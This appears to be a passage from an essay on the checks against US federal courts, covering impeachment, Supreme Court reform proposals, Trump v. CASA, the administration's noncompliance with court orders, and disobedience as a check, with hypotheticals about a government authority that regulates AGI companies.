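Impeachment is the weakest of these checks on what judges decide. Removing a judge takes a majority of the House and two-thirds of the Senate. By 2025 the House had impeached fifteen federal judges and the Senate had removed eight. The Senate acquitted the only Justice among the fifteen, Samuel Chase, in 1805, and since then Congress has generally accepted that it should not remove judges for their rulings. When Trump called for a judge's impeachment in March 2025 over an order to stop deportation flights, Chief Justice Roberts publicly answered that the proper response to a ruling is an appeal.

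Supporters of court reform see the midterm results as an opening. Balls & Strikes' *Democrats Need to Talk About Supreme Court Expansion Now* (2026) called on Democrats to start building support for expansion the day after the vote. In *Every 2028 Democrat Needs a Plan to Break the Supreme Court*, Mystal (2026) wants every presidential candidate to commit to it. In *Democrats could dust off plans for Supreme Court reforms*, CBS News expects the party to revive older proposals. Talking Points Memo's *What Democrats Have, and Haven’t, Said About Supreme Court Reform* describes how an idea from the party's left is becoming a more moderate position.

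For now, Democrats are not projected to have enough seats to override a veto. Balls & Strikes cited projections of 258 Democratic seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, but an override takes 290 and 67, and Trump will be in office until January 2029. Democrats would also need either sixty votes in the Senate or a change to the rule that requires sixty. Senator Cory Booker supports changing the rule.

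Other bills would change procedure. An index of bills from 2025 on GovInfo, the government's publishing site, lists one that would make the Justices explain their decisions and disclose their votes in cases about injunctions. Another would send appeals against nationwide injunctions straight to the Supreme Court.

### Appeals and Trump v. CASA

Higher courts check lower ones more often than Congress or the president does. A recent example is Trump v. CASA, which began with a January 2025 executive order that denied citizenship to some children born in the United States to immigrants. Three trial judges issued injunctions blocking the order nationwide. The government asked the Supreme Court to narrow the injunctions, but not to decide whether the order was constitutional.

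In June 2025 Justice Barrett, writing for six Justices, narrowed injunctions that had protected people who never sued. She reasoned that the Judiciary Act of 1789 gave federal courts only the kinds of remedy that English courts of equity offered at the time, and that those courts did not issue orders protecting everybody. Under the ruling, a judge may give complete relief to the people who sued, but generally no more. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the government could now apply an unlawful policy to anyone who had not gone to court.

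The decision left judges other ways to block a policy nationwide. People can still sue as a class, and within two weeks a judge in New Hampshire had blocked the citizenship order for a nationwide class of affected children. The Court did not decide whether the APA lets a judge void a regulation for everyone. If it does, an AI company could ask a single judge to strike down an AGI authority's rule for the whole industry.

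The Supreme Court ruled against the citizenship order in the summer of 2026, a year after CASA. Trump then asked Congress for a law ending birthright citizenship, but House Speaker Mike Johnson said that would probably take a constitutional amendment, Roll Call reports.

The judiciary can limit its own power, as it did in CASA when six Justices took universal injunctions away from hundreds of trial judges. But much of that power moved up to the Supreme Court. Justice Kavanaugh wrote separately that the Court should usually decide whether a major new policy takes effect nationwide while lawsuits continue. Appeals work well against a single stubborn judge, but a decision by a majority of the Justices can't be appealed.

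### Different judges or weaker courts

*Democratizing the Supreme Court* (2021), by law professors Ryan Doerfler of Harvard and Samuel Moyn of Yale, divides court reforms into two kinds. Personnel reforms, such as more seats or fixed terms, change who the judges are. Disempowering reforms reduce what judges decide. For example, Congress might take away jurisdiction or require a supermajority of Justices to strike down a federal statute.

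Doerfler and Moyn would rather reduce the courts' power than change their members. They argue that new judges would have as much power over elected officials as the old ones, and that reformers who object to judicial rule should not settle for judges they like better. Their argument is consistent with Waldron's objection, which does not depend on how judges vote. Changing the judges suits people who accept how much power the courts have but object to who sits on them.

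Opponents answer that a country cannot weaken its courts in ordinary times and expect them to restrain a dangerous president later. Officials obey judges' orders partly out of habit, and Congress could not restore that habit by passing a law in an emergency.

The strength of this reply depends on which power Congress removes. A supermajority rule for striking down federal statutes would not have affected the tariff case, where the Court found that the president had gone beyond a statute. Such a rule could take away much of the courts' power over Congress while leaving nearly all of their power over the executive. Stripping courts of jurisdiction over agencies, however, would leave judges unable to stop a president from using an AGI authority against a rival company, and Congress would probably need the president's signature to restore that jurisdiction.

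The reply also assumes that strong courts restrain presidents when it matters, and the record since January 2025 is mixed.

### Whether officials obey

As Hamilton stressed, courts depend on the executive to carry out their rulings. A judge can hold a disobedient official in contempt and order fines or jail. But the marshals who enforce such orders belong to the executive branch (NationofChange, *Trump administration defies one in three court orders, undermining rule of law*, 2025), and the president can pardon criminal contempt.

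*Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) reports an Associated Press review of court records from the second Trump administration's first 15 months. Judges found violations of their orders in at least 31 lawsuits over policy, about one in eight of the lawsuits in which courts had blocked the administration at least temporarily. Scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations in any other recent full presidential term, including Trump's first. The administration therefore seems to obey most orders, but it disobeys far more than its predecessors did.

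NationofChange's much higher figure comes from a Washington Post count in July 2025, which found problems in 57 of 165 adverse rulings, or 35 percent. The Post included cases in which officials misstated facts, withheld documents or found procedural ways around a ruling. The Associated Press counted only lawsuits in which a judge had found a violation. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2025) lists 34 cases up to March 2026 in which judges raised concerns about disobedience, close to the Associated Press's number.

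There are far more immigration cases. Just Security reports at least 740 habeas cases with violations by June 2026. Pompilio's count for Lawfare, which includes only cases in which officials did not fully carry out a judge's specific order, had passed 350 by April (Roberts, Pompilio and Patja, 2026, *Katherine Pompilio on Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases*). Some of these violations were minor, such as a missed filing, but others kept people in jail after a judge had ordered their release.

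The 740 known violations are a small share of all habeas petitions. ProPublica's total of 100,793 petitions runs to December, but even if detainees had filed only half of those by June, the violations would come to about 1.5 percent. The true rate is probably higher, because many petitions never lead to an order that officials could disobey, and judges never learn of some violations. The violations also came in bursts. Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal trial judge in Minnesota and a George W. Bush appointee, wrote that the immigration agency ICE "is not a law unto itself," as Just Security quotes him. He also wrote that ICE had probably violated more orders in January 2026 than some agencies had in their entire existence.

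Officials rarely admit to defying a judge. In *Legalistic Noncompliance*, Deacon and Litman (2026) describe how the administration uses legal arguments to claim it is complying when it is not. In 2025, Judge William Smith barred the Department of Homeland Security from making disaster relief depend on states' help with immigration enforcement. The department kept the condition in some grants but wrote that it would apply only if a higher court lifted his order, a move Smith called "ham-handed". Deacon and Litman worry that such tactics hide disobedience from the public while making it clear to judges and officials.

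The White House says that it complies with lawful rulings and that higher courts have overturned unlawful ones. In 15 of the 31 lawsuits, a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited the trial judge's response to the violation, or both. Those rulings support the complaint that some trial judges went too far, but they do not excuse the disobedience. An order binds officials until a court lifts it, and officials who ignore orders they expect a higher court to overturn are acting as judges in their own case, which is what Gorsuch accused agencies of doing under Chevron. Sotomayor also blamed her colleagues, writing in a 2025 dissent that the Court "rewards noncompliance".

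The administration backed down in about a third of the 31 lawsuits. This can be slow, as the best-known deportation case shows. In April 2025 the Supreme Court told the government to help bring back Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it had deported to El Salvador despite an order against sending him there. He returned in June, only after the trial judge had found a "willful and bad faith refusal" by the government to hand over information about the case.

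Judges have been slow to punish officials who defy court orders. In February, De La Hoz (2026) wrote in *Judges Have One Defense Against Trump They (Mostly) Haven’t Used Yet* that few judges had turned to contempt, partly for good reason. Some fear that officials would ignore a contempt ruling too, showing everyone that the courts could do nothing more. That reluctance has begun to ease. In September, a judge appointed by Trump again held his administration in contempt over a deportation (Lotz, 2026, *Trump-appointed judge again holds admin in contempt over deportation*).

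Courts would find it harder to detect disobedience by an AGI authority than in a deportation case. When a judge orders the government to return a deported man, his family and lawyers can tell the judge if he has not come home. If the authority were ordered to stop searching government records for its critics, it could run the same search under another name, and outsiders might not know.

### Disobedience as a check

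Refusing to obey a court is also a check on it, and it is faster than the other checks and needs no votes in Congress. Some of its defenders have had good motives. Abraham Lincoln accepted that the Dred Scott decision of 1857 bound the parties to the case, but he refused to treat it as settling the country's policy on slavery. He went further in 1861, when Chief Justice Taney ruled that the president had no power to suspend habeas corpus and the army still kept holding John Merryman, a suspected Confederate sympathizer.

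An override, a new appointment or a limit on jurisdiction changes what courts will decide later, but officials must still follow existing rulings. Disobedience removes that duty for good rulings as well as bad ones, and a court cannot check officials who obey it only when they agree. Suppose a judge wrongly voids an order halting a dangerous training run, and the president tells the authority to enforce the halt anyway. He may prevent a disaster, but the next company to win in court might be one he targeted only because it criticized him, and it would have no better way to make him obey.
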